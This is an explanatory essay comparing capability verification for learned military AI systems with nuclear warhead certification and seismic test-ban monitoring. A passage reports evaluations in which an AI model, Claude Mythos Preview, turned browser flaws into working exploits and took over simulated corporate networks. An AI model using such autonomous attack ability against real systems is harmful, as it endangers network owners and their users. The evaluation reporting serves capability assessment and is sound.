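# Verifying what learned military systems can do, and what this means for doctrine and arms control

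## What verifying a capability means, and how learned systems differ from engineered ones

Verifying a military capability means establishing what a weapon or other system can do, and under what conditions, from evidence that people other than its makers can check. Armed forces want that evidence before they field a system or write doctrine, the principles and procedures by which they plan and fight, around it. Governments want it when they assess a rival's arsenal or negotiate limits on it. The established methods were developed for engineered systems, which people build to a specification and whose behaviour designers can derive from the parts and the laws governing them. Armed forces now also use learned systems, whose behaviour comes from parameters that a computer fits to data rather than from rules that a designer wrote. Several of the established methods provide weaker evidence about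 learned systems.

### Three cases

A nuclear warhead is a clear example of an engineered system. Its yield is the energy its explosion releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Trident missiles on US submarines carry mainly two types of warhead, the W76-1 and the W88. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, gives their yields as 90 and 455 kilotons respectively. A planner can learn a great deal from a warhead's yield, which does not change with the crew or the country.

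The war in Ukraine provides an example of a learned system. Jamming there often cuts the link between a drone and its operator, and software then has to steer the last stretch of the flight. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained that the software compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the target. An operator may still guide the drone to the right area before it starts to search alone. A network that recognises vehicles for such a drone is a single-task system, meaning a learned system trained for one function. The claim that it finds nine trucks in ten is of little use without the operating conditions, which are the places, targets, weather, sensors and enemy actions for which the claim holds.

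The third case is a planning staff that uses a general-purpose model. Such a model, usually a large language model, can attempt many tasks that nobody listed in advance. In July 2026 the US Army took COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool that uses generative AI, to a large exercise at Fort Irwin in California. Its developers hope to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a release from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Commercial models have spread further. More than 1.7 million of the US defence department's 3 million people had opened its GenAI.mil platform within nine months of the launch, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. The department intends the platform's version of ChatGPT to be used for planning,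 policy, logistics and administration. No unit exists for measuring what these models add to a plan in the way that kilotons measure explosive yield.

### Two meanings of verification

Engineers and diplomats use "verification" to mean different things. System verification is showing that a system meets its stated requirements. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) described treaty verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations.

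The two jobs differ mostly in access. An engineer who verifies a W88 warhead has the drawings, the parts and the maker's help, while a foreign inspector has only the access the treaty grants and faces a host with secrets to protect, some of them legitimate. The panel accepted that inspectors may be unable to detect some violations, or to confirm that what they have found is illicit, especially with items that also have civilian uses. Inspectors lose even this limited access when a treaty lapses. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, their chapter for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, that the end of the New START treaty in February 2026 removed the official declarations on US and Russian strategic deployments. Outsiders also have to estimate the size of the whole Russian stockpile. The commander of US Strategic Command spoke in March of about 4,600 warheads,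 while SIPRI estimates nearer 4,400.

For warheads, both jobs still depend on measurement, and measurement requires calibration, which means using known cases to establish how an instrument's readings relate to true values. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification works because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur.

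Verification checks whether a system was built correctly, while validation checks whether it suits its intended use. SEBoK's systems engineering glossary entry *Verification (glossary)* (2025) makes this distinction. *Product Verification*, a chapter of NASA's engineering guidance, phrases the verification question as "Was the end product realized right?" and the validation question as "Was the right end product realized?" A drone can meet a written requirement to recognise 95 of every 100 trucks in daylight and still be unsuitable for a unit that fights at night, or for a war in which both armies and the local farmers drive the same model of truck.

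US Air Force practice roughly follows this division, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force). Developmental testing checks an aircraft against its technical specifications, and operational testing then checks whether representative crews can accomplish a mission with it in realistic conditions. Testing the planning model consists almost entirely of validation, because there are so few written requirements to verify it against.

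### Training, weights and test data

A digital image reaches the drone's computer as a grid of numbers. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. It repeats this layer after layer. The last layer produces scores for "truck", "tank" and "no vehicle", which are worthless as long as the weights are random.

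Training sets the weights. Developers collect images in which people have marked the vehicles, run them through the network and measure how far the scores are from the right answers. The computer uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly at once. If *w* stands for the weights and *L*(*w*) for the average error, each step replaces *w* with *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*), where ∇*L*(*w*) measures how strongly each weight affects the error and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many steps the scores are mostly right, although nobody has written a rule about wheels or turrets. The trained network applies the same weights to each new image. It does not look through stored training pictures, although Hetman's description might suggest that it does.

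Standard vision models train on millions of images, according to the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023). Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine, Hale reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (2026). Training on this data takes compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, which developers usually count in operations. Large language models are trained the same way, but on text. The network learns to predict the next word in passages from millions of web pages, and further rounds of training then shape how it answers. Predicting text about everything from road bridges to computer code improves many skills at once, without developers choosing each one.

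A network can score well on its training images by learning details peculiar to those images, so developers hold back some labelled images and test on those. The best-known public contest of this kind, ImageNet, used 1,000 classes of object and kept the labels of its test images secret. In 2012 a network called AlexNet left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the images. By 2015 another network had reduced that error to 4.94 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for a human.

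Those results were measured on ImageNet's pictures. The committee wrote that for a figure to hold in operations, the data have to represent the conditions of deployment, and that the hard part is completeness, meaning coverage of everything the system might encounter. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256 to the power of 10,000 possible forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Most of those forms are visual noise, but the meaningful ones are still far too numerous for any test programme to cover. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data developers used for training or testing and what the system encounters in use.

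### Where learned and engineered systems part

The W88 warhead's yield was chosen before any was built, and engineers made every drawing to achieve it. The drone's vehicle recogniser also has a written requirement, perhaps a detection rate at a certain height, but it learns what counts as a "military truck" from labelled images. If the labellers marked armoured ambulances as armoured vehicles, the drone will too, even if the contract requires otherwise. The planning model's developers did not have any particular staff's work in mind, and its users decide what it is for as they use it.

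Engineers can also infer how engineered hardware will behave between tested conditions. Materials science explains why a casing that holds at minus 40 degrees and at plus 50 will hold at 20. NASA's engineers can therefore test a design at the extremes of its performance envelope, the range of conditions within which a system is known to meet its specification, and rely on it to work in the conditions between them. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, the computer scientist David Parnas (1985) argued more generally that there can be "no hidden surprises" in a system described by continuous functions, since small changes in the input produce correspondingly small changes in the output.

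Although most neural networks are continuous functions, testers cannot safely infer how a network will behave between the conditions they tested. This is because the function can be so steep that a change too slight for a person to notice changes the label from "truck" to "no vehicle", and because the label is an all-or-nothing choice. Success on snow and on summer grass is therefore little evidence of success during a thaw. The National Academies committee found networks at least as fragile as older vision methods when an adversary deliberately corrupts the input. The committee also considered it certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways.

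When a mechanical part fails, engineers can remove it, measure it and find the dimension that is outside its tolerance, the permitted deviation from the specified value. If the drone mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the error comes from the combined effect of a very large number of the network's weights, and none of them is out of tolerance because no weight ever had a specified value. The usual remedy is to add pictures of buses to the training data and retrain the network, which also changes how it responds to other things. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a network's internal parts do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence conclusive enough for experts across the field to accept. NASA recognises four ways to verify a requirement: analysis, inspection, demonstration and test. Analysis and inspection contribute much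 less with a large network than with a warhead, so verification depends more on demonstration and test.

A warhead such as the W88 has a few known effects, and nobody expects it to gain new ones, but general-purpose models do gain abilities that surprise their makers. When the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported an experiment in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The previous model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and the new one succeeded 181 times. *Mythos shock*, in The Indian Express, quotes Anthropic as saying it "did not explicitly train" the model for this. The company attributed the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. If a staff tested such a model only on planning work, its capability inventory, a list of what the system can do with the evidence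 for each entry, would omit the model's most dangerous ability.

Such a list also tends to be better evidence of what a system can do than of what it cannot. A success shows that the system can reach a given level of capability, but a failure does not set an upper limit, because better capability elicitation (drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training) might have turned it into a success.

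Evidence about learned systems also goes out of date quickly. NASA verifies a design once, no matter how many units are built, as long as the design does not change. Retraining a model changes its design, and the National Academies committee holds that every retrained model is a new version that needs its own evaluation. COA-GPT is designed to let researchers swap components without rebuilding the whole system, which is useful for experiments but makes test results go out of date sooner.

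Tests of Mythos Preview by the British government's AI Security Institute show how quickly a capability finding can go out of date. In April 2026, the model took over a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task, in 3 of 10 runs, but it did not finish a second simulation built around industrial control equipment, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. About a month later, a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the model) succeeded in 6 of 10 runs on the first simulation and 3 of 10 on the second, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports. With ten runs each, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six. The second result is firmer evidence because a single completed run is enough to raise the lower bound on what the model can do. Anyone still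 relying on the April result would have set that bound too low.

The two kinds of system differ most in how easily they can be copied. Fujimoto and Benz, following an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that nuclear weapons are physical objects that need heavy infrastructure, whereas AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Building another W88 warhead takes fissile material and a specialised plant, while fielding another copy of the vehicle recogniser takes a data link and a drone with a suitable processor. An inspector can count warheads but learns little from counting files, because the owner can double their number overnight.

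Exact copying also changes what testing means. NASA runs acceptance tests on every flight unit because workmanship varies from one to the next. Copies of the weights are identical, so they don't need to be tested one by one, though cameras and their mountings still differ. But identical copies create a worse problem, which engineers call common-mode failure, where one flaw makes many copies of a system fail together. If melting snow defeats the recogniser in one drone, it defeats the recogniser in every drone in the fleet on the same morning.

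### A matter of degree

The division between engineered and learned systems is not sharp, because large engineered programs are also hard to verify. Parnas was writing about conventional software, which programmers would have written line by line. He had just resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s US plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, because he believed nobody could make its software trustworthy. Older digital devices had so few internal states that engineers could test them all. A large program has far too many, and the functions that describe it are not continuous, so correct behaviour at two tested points does not guarantee correct behaviour at a third. Even minor changes to military aircraft software required extensive ground tests and then flight tests, and bugs still turned up in battle.

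Conventional code still has one advantage, because programmers can divide it into modules that each handle few enough cases to analyze completely. Parnas traced the remaining surprises to interactions between them. A large network has no comparable parts that its makers designed to be understood separately.

Small networks can be easier to check than large programs. If a network has a few dozen weights and two inputs, say airspeed and height, an engineer can plot its output across the full range of both inputs and look for abrupt changes. Most real equipment combines learned and engineered parts. The drone's battery, motors and airframe are engineered parts with data sheets, its flight software is conventional code, and only the recogniser is learned, so a tester needs a different kind of evidence for each.

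## How an engineered weapon is certified

Certification is the formal decision that a weapon meets its requirements. *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006) describes certification of US nuclear warheads as a process that ends with a declaration by the directors of the weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear parts, while Sandia is responsible for most of the others, such as the firing circuits. Warheads are hard to certify because the United States has not test-detonated one since 1992, so the laboratories must certify a device they cannot fully test.

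### From the requirement to the stockpile

Certifying a nuclear warhead starts with three documents, which Raboin (2013) describes for newcomers at Livermore in *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*. One states what the warhead must do, another specifies its shape, power supply and electrical connections, and the third describes the conditions it will meet between storage and the target. The defence department negotiates them with the laboratories and with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories. Each requirement must be measurable, such as a yield of a given number of kilotons. Engineers then break the requirements down into about 100 narrower ones for subsystems and parts. More than 500 dimensions, material properties and other characteristics can affect whether the warhead meets them. The engineers expect the warhead to meet its overall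 requirements if every part meets its own.

Every part has tolerances, and manufacturing variation is usually the largest source of uncertainty. Even the strength of ordinary structural steel has a standard deviation of 5 to 7 per cent of its average. Parts that each pass inspection can still fail when assembled, as when a shaft of the largest permitted diameter is paired with a hole of the smallest.

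Engineers assess the design at the edges of its performance envelope, in the worst conditions that the requirements allow, however unlikely those are. For warheads the worst case is commonly "old and cold". Raboin notes that US aviation rules are similarly cautious. Aircraft structures must withstand 1.5 times the largest loads expected in service. If the failure of a single part would endanger the aircraft, designers must use a strength value that 99 per cent of the material exceeds, with 95 per cent confidence.

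When an inspection, a component test or a flight test reveals an anomaly, the laboratory opens a "significant finding investigation". Engineers identify which requirements the anomaly affects and how much it reduces performance. The yearly review of each warhead type covers the results of closed investigations and the significance of open ones, according to the US National Research Council.

Surveillance of the ageing stock reveals many of these anomalies. The standard sample is 22 warheads of a given type over two years, which gives a 90 per cent chance of catching a defect that affects one warhead in ten. The chance falls to about 20 per cent if the defect affects one in a hundred. Raboin also complains that the two-year window confuses outsiders. A laboratory could cut its inspections from 11 a year to 9 and, by counting over three years instead of two, report that its chance of detection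 had risen to 94 per cent.

### The figures that planners use

Military planners see little of this work and use a few summary figures instead. The best known is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point within which half the warheads should land. Two others are reliability, the probability that a weapon works as intended when used, and probability of damage, the chance that an attack does a specified amount of damage to a specified target.

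Yield enters the calculation through the lethal radius, the distance at which the explosion still does the required damage. For blast, this distance grows with the cube root of the yield. The W88 warhead has about five times the yield of the W76-1, but its blast reaches only about 1.7 times as far. If misses scatter evenly around the aim point in a bell curve, and damage is certain inside the lethal radius *r* and absent outside it, then the probability of damage is

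*P* = *R* × (1 − 0.5^*k*), where *k* = (*r*/CEP)²

and *R* is the reliability. With a lethal radius of 200 metres, a CEP of 100 metres and a reliability of 0.9, *k* is 4 and *P* is about 0.84. Two such warheads raise it to about 0.98, provided that they fail independently.

The reliability figure is less certain than it looks. Sandia can test many of its components often enough to estimate how frequently they fail. The nuclear package never had enough tests for that, even before 1992, and Raboin reports that the laboratories assert its reliability to be 1.0. Statisticians would normally add a confidence level to show how far a small sample might mislead. The laboratories stopped reporting one in the mid-1960s because it would cover only sampling error, and readers might think it also covered errors in expert judgement. A planner who puts 0.9 into the formula therefore makes no allowance for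 doubt about the nuclear explosion itself.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories handle that doubt with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), which they began using in 2001, according to the National Research Council. It applies best to processes that either happen or fail to happen. In most modern warheads, a first nuclear stage, the primary, must release enough energy to set off a second stage, the secondary. If the primary falls short, the total yield collapses. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) call this drop a cliff in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, their review of the method for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They compare the process to ignition in a petrol engine. Below a certain spark energy the fuel does not burn, and well above it the strength of the spark hardly matters.

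Suppose the secondary needs 6 units of energy and engineers expect the primary to deliver 9 in the worst permitted conditions. The margin *M* is the difference, 9 − 6 = 3. The uncertainty *U* is an estimate of the possible combined error in the two values. If *U* is 1.5, then *M*/*U* = 2, so the expected output exceeds what the secondary needs by twice the estimated error.

Engineers repeat this for every critical stage of the explosion and every failure mode they can identify, then work on the lowest ratios. The laboratories told Eardley and colleagues of ratios between 2 and 10 for most of the failure modes they had studied. One component of one weapon had an unsatisfactory ratio, so the laboratory changed the design to raise it, which slightly lowered the ratio of another part. This is good evidence that the method helps engineers decide where to work.

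The ratio is much weaker evidence of how often a warhead would fail. In the example, if errors follow a bell curve and *U* is one standard deviation, the chance of failure is about 2.3 per cent. If *U* is a firm limit on the error, the chance is zero. If the errors follow a curve with long tails, such as a Lorentzian with a half-width of 1.5, it is nearly 15 per cent. For nuclear components there are too few data to tell which curve is right. Nobody has a way to combine the ratios into one probability for the whole warhead either. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), cites NNSA's own science advisers, who had seen no evidence that such a method existed even in principle. The laboratories replied that they do not attempt the calculation.

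The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology* (2009) judged the method "sound and valuable" but considered the list of critical stages incomplete. A high ratio for every known failure mode does not protect against an unknown one. Raising one ratio can also lower another. For example, adding plutonium to a primary raises its yield margin but may reduce the margin that keeps an accidental detonation from producing a nuclear explosion.

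The council's committee also showed why a single percentage can mislead. If loose manufacturing makes one warhead in ten a dud, firing two at a target gives a 99 per cent chance that at least one works. But if the warheads are practically identical, and the 10 per cent is doubt about a property of a material they all contain, then either all of them work or none does, and firing a second leaves the chance of success at 90 per cent. The two-warhead calculation above assumed that warheads fail independently, but doubts about the physics of a design mostly apply to every warhead at once.

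### How large is the uncertainty?

Most of the argument about the method concerns *U*. In the 2007 assessments, Livermore set it at one standard deviation and Los Alamos at two, as the National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* (2009) records. Analysts also combine errors differently. Suppose that the 1.5 in the example comes from an error of 0.9 in the energy needed and one of 1.2 in the energy delivered. Raboin squares such errors, adds the squares and takes the root, which gives 1.5. The council's own diagram adds them directly, which gives 2.1. Eardley and colleagues subtract *U* from the margin before they divide. The same warhead then gets four sets of figures:

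| Convention | *M* | *U* | *M*/*U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation, root of summed squares | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| One standard deviation, errors added | 3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Two standard deviations, root of summed squares | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| *U* subtracted from the margin first | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The council asked for an agreed definition, which would remove these differences but would not settle how to find the errors. Los Alamos mainly varied the inputs to its simulations, such as the mass of the plutonium core, to see how the yield changed. Livermore tried to build one model that explained the test results of many different primaries, which also exposes mistakes in the model. The council saw value in keeping both approaches but had found no organised attempt to compare them.

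When analysts estimate *U* by varying the inputs, the result depends partly on what they choose to vary. The committee saw analyses that treated every value within a chosen range as equally likely, and it warned that adding more uncertain inputs would almost certainly widen the spread of results. GAO reports that Los Alamos, wary of false precision, preferred not to give a single ratio for each critical stage of the W76, partly because the defence department might think the method more formal than it was. Livermore did calculate one for a warhead it was responsible for, but conceded that its way of combining the errors had limited scientific support.

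### Why the method needs physics and old tests

The laboratories can no longer locate the cliff by setting off primaries of decreasing strength, so they calculate its position with computer models of the explosion. The National Research Council points out that only comparison with experiments can show how wrong a model is. The models contain four adjustable numbers, or "knobs", which stand in for processes that physicists do not understand in detail. The laboratories set these knobs to match old nuclear tests and related experiments, so they use the test archive both to build the models and to check them.

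The designers of the first atomic bombs worked from physics, without an archive of past tests. The type used on Hiroshima had never been tested, and the type used on Nagasaki had been tested once. The National Research Council's *QMU and the RRW Program* (2009) notes that the designers predicted yields to within a factor of two. This was remarkable in 1945, but an error of that size would far exceed the margin in the example, since a primary expected to deliver 9 units might deliver 4.5.

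The council puts the archive at about 1,200 US tests, while US data quoted by TASS, the Russian state news agency, give 1,030. The higher figure may separately count devices fired together in one test. Only a small fraction of the archive bears directly on any one design. Eardley and colleagues consider the archive too small for statistics, and not diverse enough in the weapon functions it covers, so it is used to test the physics. The council would accept certifying a new warhead without explosive tests only if the design stayed "close" to tested ones, preferably between two of them, and its ratios exceeded about 3. The laboratories had no agreed measure of closeness. Experts judged it case by case, looking at whether a change moved the design towards or away from a cliff, and the number of people with the experience to do this is shrinking.

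The annual certification still rests on this combination of models, old tests and non-nuclear experiments. In May 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable, according to TASS's *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*. President Trump had ordered nuclear testing to resume in October 2025. Five months after that order, a State Department official said the government had not decided what form the testing would take, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*.

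### Surprises

Engineered weapons have also surprised their makers. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce the tritium the reaction needed, and had treated the more plentiful lithium-7 as almost inert. Fast neutrons from the explosion split the lithium-7 as well, which produced much more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The mistake was in the physical model, so tighter tolerances would not have prevented the excess yield.

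From informal talks with laboratory staff, Eardley and colleagues estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 US tests, or 2 per cent, had confounded the experts. The figure is rough because they had not gone through the records. It probably overstates the risk for weapons now in service, since some tests deliberately explored uncertain designs and the modern stockpile has been studied more closely. Their comparison with the Space Shuttle is less reassuring, since NASA once put the chance of a fatal crash at one in 100,000 and the actual rate was between one and two in a hundred. They wanted any public statement about the stockpile's reliability to allow for mistakes by the experts.

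Weapons already in service also develop problems. Goodwin and Juzaitis expected a major "surprise" in the stockpile every few years, and listed design flaws, manufacturing flaws and ageing among the causes of degraded performance. But the owners of an engineered weapon can usually learn from a surprise. Once physicists knew how lithium-7 behaved, they could measure the reaction and include it in the calculations for later designs.

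### What a learned system lacks

Some parts of this method are easier to apply to the drone's vehicle recogniser than to a warhead. No treaty prevents the recogniser's developers from running a million test images through it, and they can run the network itself instead of an approximate simulation. They can also calculate a margin. If the drone attacks when the score for "truck" reaches 6, and a particular image scores 9, then *M* is 3 for that image.

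The uncertainty, *U*, is difficult to estimate for the recogniser. A warhead engineer takes the known spread in a material or a dimension and uses physical equations to calculate its effect on the yield. No equation connects melting snow, mud or a camouflage net to the recogniser's score, so developers can only measure how scores vary across the images they have. The warhead codes have four "knobs", or parameters set to fit past data, which the National Research Council considers the largest gap in the science of nuclear explosions. Training sets all of the recogniser's weights in this way.

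The recogniser also lacks the chain of narrower requirements. Engineers can ask what a cushion inside a warhead is for and what would follow if it failed, but nobody wrote a requirement for the network's ninth layer. Engineers therefore have to list its failure modes mainly from failures that somebody has already seen or thought to test for. Surveillance would also need a different target, because the weights do not corrode in storage. Inspectors would learn more by sampling battlefield conditions, which may have changed if, for example, the enemy has repainted its trucks.

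For a general-purpose model used by a planning staff, the method stops at an earlier step. The quality of a plan has no unit, so evaluators cannot set a required value or measure a margin against it.

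## How one state measures another's weapons

American engineers can open a W88, an American warhead, and measure its parts, but they had to estimate the yield of a Soviet warhead from the ground motion that its test caused thousands of kilometres away. The accuracy of those estimates became a diplomatic problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Both governments said they observed the limit from 1976, but the treaty entered into force only in December 1990, after a long American argument about whether anyone could verify compliance.

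According to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons on nuclear tests, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the defence secretary insisted on it. Experts thought that seismic stations abroad could monitor any of the three limits, so seismology did not determine the choice.

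Because designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. Officials called this the "whoops" clause. The long dispute that followed was about errors in measuring yields, which the clause did not cover.

### From ground motion to kilotons

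An underground explosion squeezes the surrounding rock and sends out P waves, which travel through the body of the Earth much as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the wave's largest swing, *A*, in nanometres, and the duration of one cycle, *T*, in seconds. The magnitude is *m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*, where *C* corrects for distance. Analysts average the magnitudes from many stations. The logarithm is to base 10, so one extra unit of magnitude means a wave ten times as large.

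A second formula converts magnitude into yield:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

*Y* is the yield in kilotons. Analysts find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to explosions with known yields. The United States used its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. It kept its official values of *a* and *b* secret, but seismologists published their own. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives log *Y* = 1.25*m* − 4.95 for large explosions in Nevada, which rearranges to *m* = 3.96 + 0.80 log *Y*. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives *m* = 4.483 + 0.787 log *Y* for Shagan River, the part of the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan where the largest tests took place after 1976.

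The slopes are almost equal, but the values of *a* differ by about half a unit. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces P waves about three times as large as one of the same yield in Nevada. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the difference to the rock deep beneath the two sites. The rock beneath Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the energy. The rock beneath the Soviet site is old, cold and solid, so it transmits the waves strongly.

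The largest Soviet tests of the late 1970s and early 1980s reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The Nevada line gives log *Y* = 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, or about 630 kilotons. The Soviet-site line gives log *Y* = (6.2 − 4.483)/0.787 = 2.18, or about 152. Analysts who had only the Nevada line could subtract a correction from the magnitude first, and the answer then depended on its size:

| Line used for magnitude 6.2 | Correction subtracted | Yield in kilotons |
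|---|---|---|
| Nevada | none | 630 |
| Nevada | 0.2, adopted by the US government in 1977 | 355 |
| Nevada | 0.45, estimated by Evernden and Marsh | 173 |
| Shagan River | none needed | 152 |

### A wrong correction and a charge of cheating

The United States had encountered this problem in 1965, when it exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island. The rock there also transmits waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Yet when the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow.

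The centre's scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine describe this as deliberate caution. A small correction made it unlikely that an illegal test would pass as legal, but it also made legal tests near the limit look illegal. The figures were published without that explanation, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

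Surface waves provided a separate check. They travel along the Earth's crust and mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so they need little correction for the site. Evernden and Marsh compared P waves and surface waves from 33 Soviet explosions. With the uncorrected Nevada line, the yields estimated from P waves were three to four times as large as those from surface waves. A correction of 0.35 to 0.45, depending on the test site, made the two sets of estimates agree. An explosion can distort surface waves by releasing strain already stored in the rock, but that could not easily explain so large and regular a gap.

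The quarrel also involved a confusion between two kinds of error. Seismologists state the doubt in a yield as an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that 95 per cent of the measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some of that spread is random and shrinks when analysts combine independent measurements. If *Z* methods each have a factor *K*, the combined factor is

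*F* = exp(ln *K*/√*Z*)

so two methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.6 together, and three give 1.5. The same arithmetic applies to a series of tests. Had the Soviet Union fired ten shots at 200 kilotons, their average would have had a factor of about 1.25, a range of roughly 160 to 250, which excludes 150. Averaging does nothing about a wrong site correction, which pushes every estimate in the same direction.

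Robert Barker, who led the US side in the testing talks, told the Senate in 1987 that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and the same chance of being measured at 600 or above. A government planning to cheat could not choose whether its test would be measured too low or too high.

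The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the whole pattern instead of single tests. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many exceeded the limit. This is what one would expect if both countries tested up to the limit, since about half of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion will be above 150.

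This evidence rules out the large violations that would have mattered most to weapon designers, but not small ones. Sykes's improved estimates still put five Soviet tests between 157 and 170 kilotons, and he accepted that seismology could not reliably detect a breach of 10 per cent or less. It could, however, identify an explosion above about 190 kilotons.

Evasion was less of a worry at these yields. A tester can muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which may reduce the low-frequency waves by a factor of 70. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that nobody could secretly build a cavity big and strong enough to muffle explosions above 10 kilotons. A much lower limit would have been far harder to check.

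### A cable beside the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted a method that did not depend on distant seismometers. It proposed CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave within a few milliseconds of the explosion. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the device and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes and short-circuits the cable at a point that moves steadily towards the surface. Equipment above ground records the shrinking length of intact cable, and analysts use this to calculate the radius of the shock front at each moment.

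Physicists call this a hydrodynamic method because rock under such pressure behaves like a fluid. A larger explosion drives the front outward faster. For the rocks in which the United States had tested, the radius *R* in metres after *t* milliseconds roughly follows

*R* = 6.29 × *Y*^(1/3) × (*t*/*Y*^(1/3))^0.475

One millisecond after the explosion, this puts the front 15.1 metres out for a yield of 150 kilotons and 13.4 metres out for 75 kilotons. Because halving the yield moves the front by only 1.7 metres, an error of one metre in the cable's position changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

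The formula also holds for only part of the shock wave's path. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, analysts got an average yield of 110 kilotons from a broad range of the data and 60 from a narrower one. They knew which range to trust from earlier tests in similar rock. Placing the device at one end of a long canister can also change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four, because energy rushes to the other end.

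CORRTEX infers a test's yield from the motion of rock, just as seismology does, although officials called it a "direct" measurement. They gave it an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. Its one real advantage was that the hot rock beneath Nevada did not affect the result. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic methods would also reach a factor of 1.3 once the Soviet site was calibrated. It saw CORRTEX as a good way to do that calibration, after which foreign crews would no longer need to attend every test. CORRTEX was useless against secret tests, because inspectors must know where to drill.

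Van der Vink and Paine believe this last defect was part of CORRTEX's appeal to officials who opposed a complete test ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which favoured a ban, so the pair were hardly neutral. But their best evidence came from the other side of the debate. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues, because time spent on it would hold off demands for a full ban.

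### The Joint Verification Experiment

At the Washington summit of December 1987, the two governments agreed to try the rival methods on real explosions. Each would fire a device of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site, and the other side's scientists would measure the explosion there. According to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), the purpose was to agree on effective verification so that the Senate could approve the treaty.

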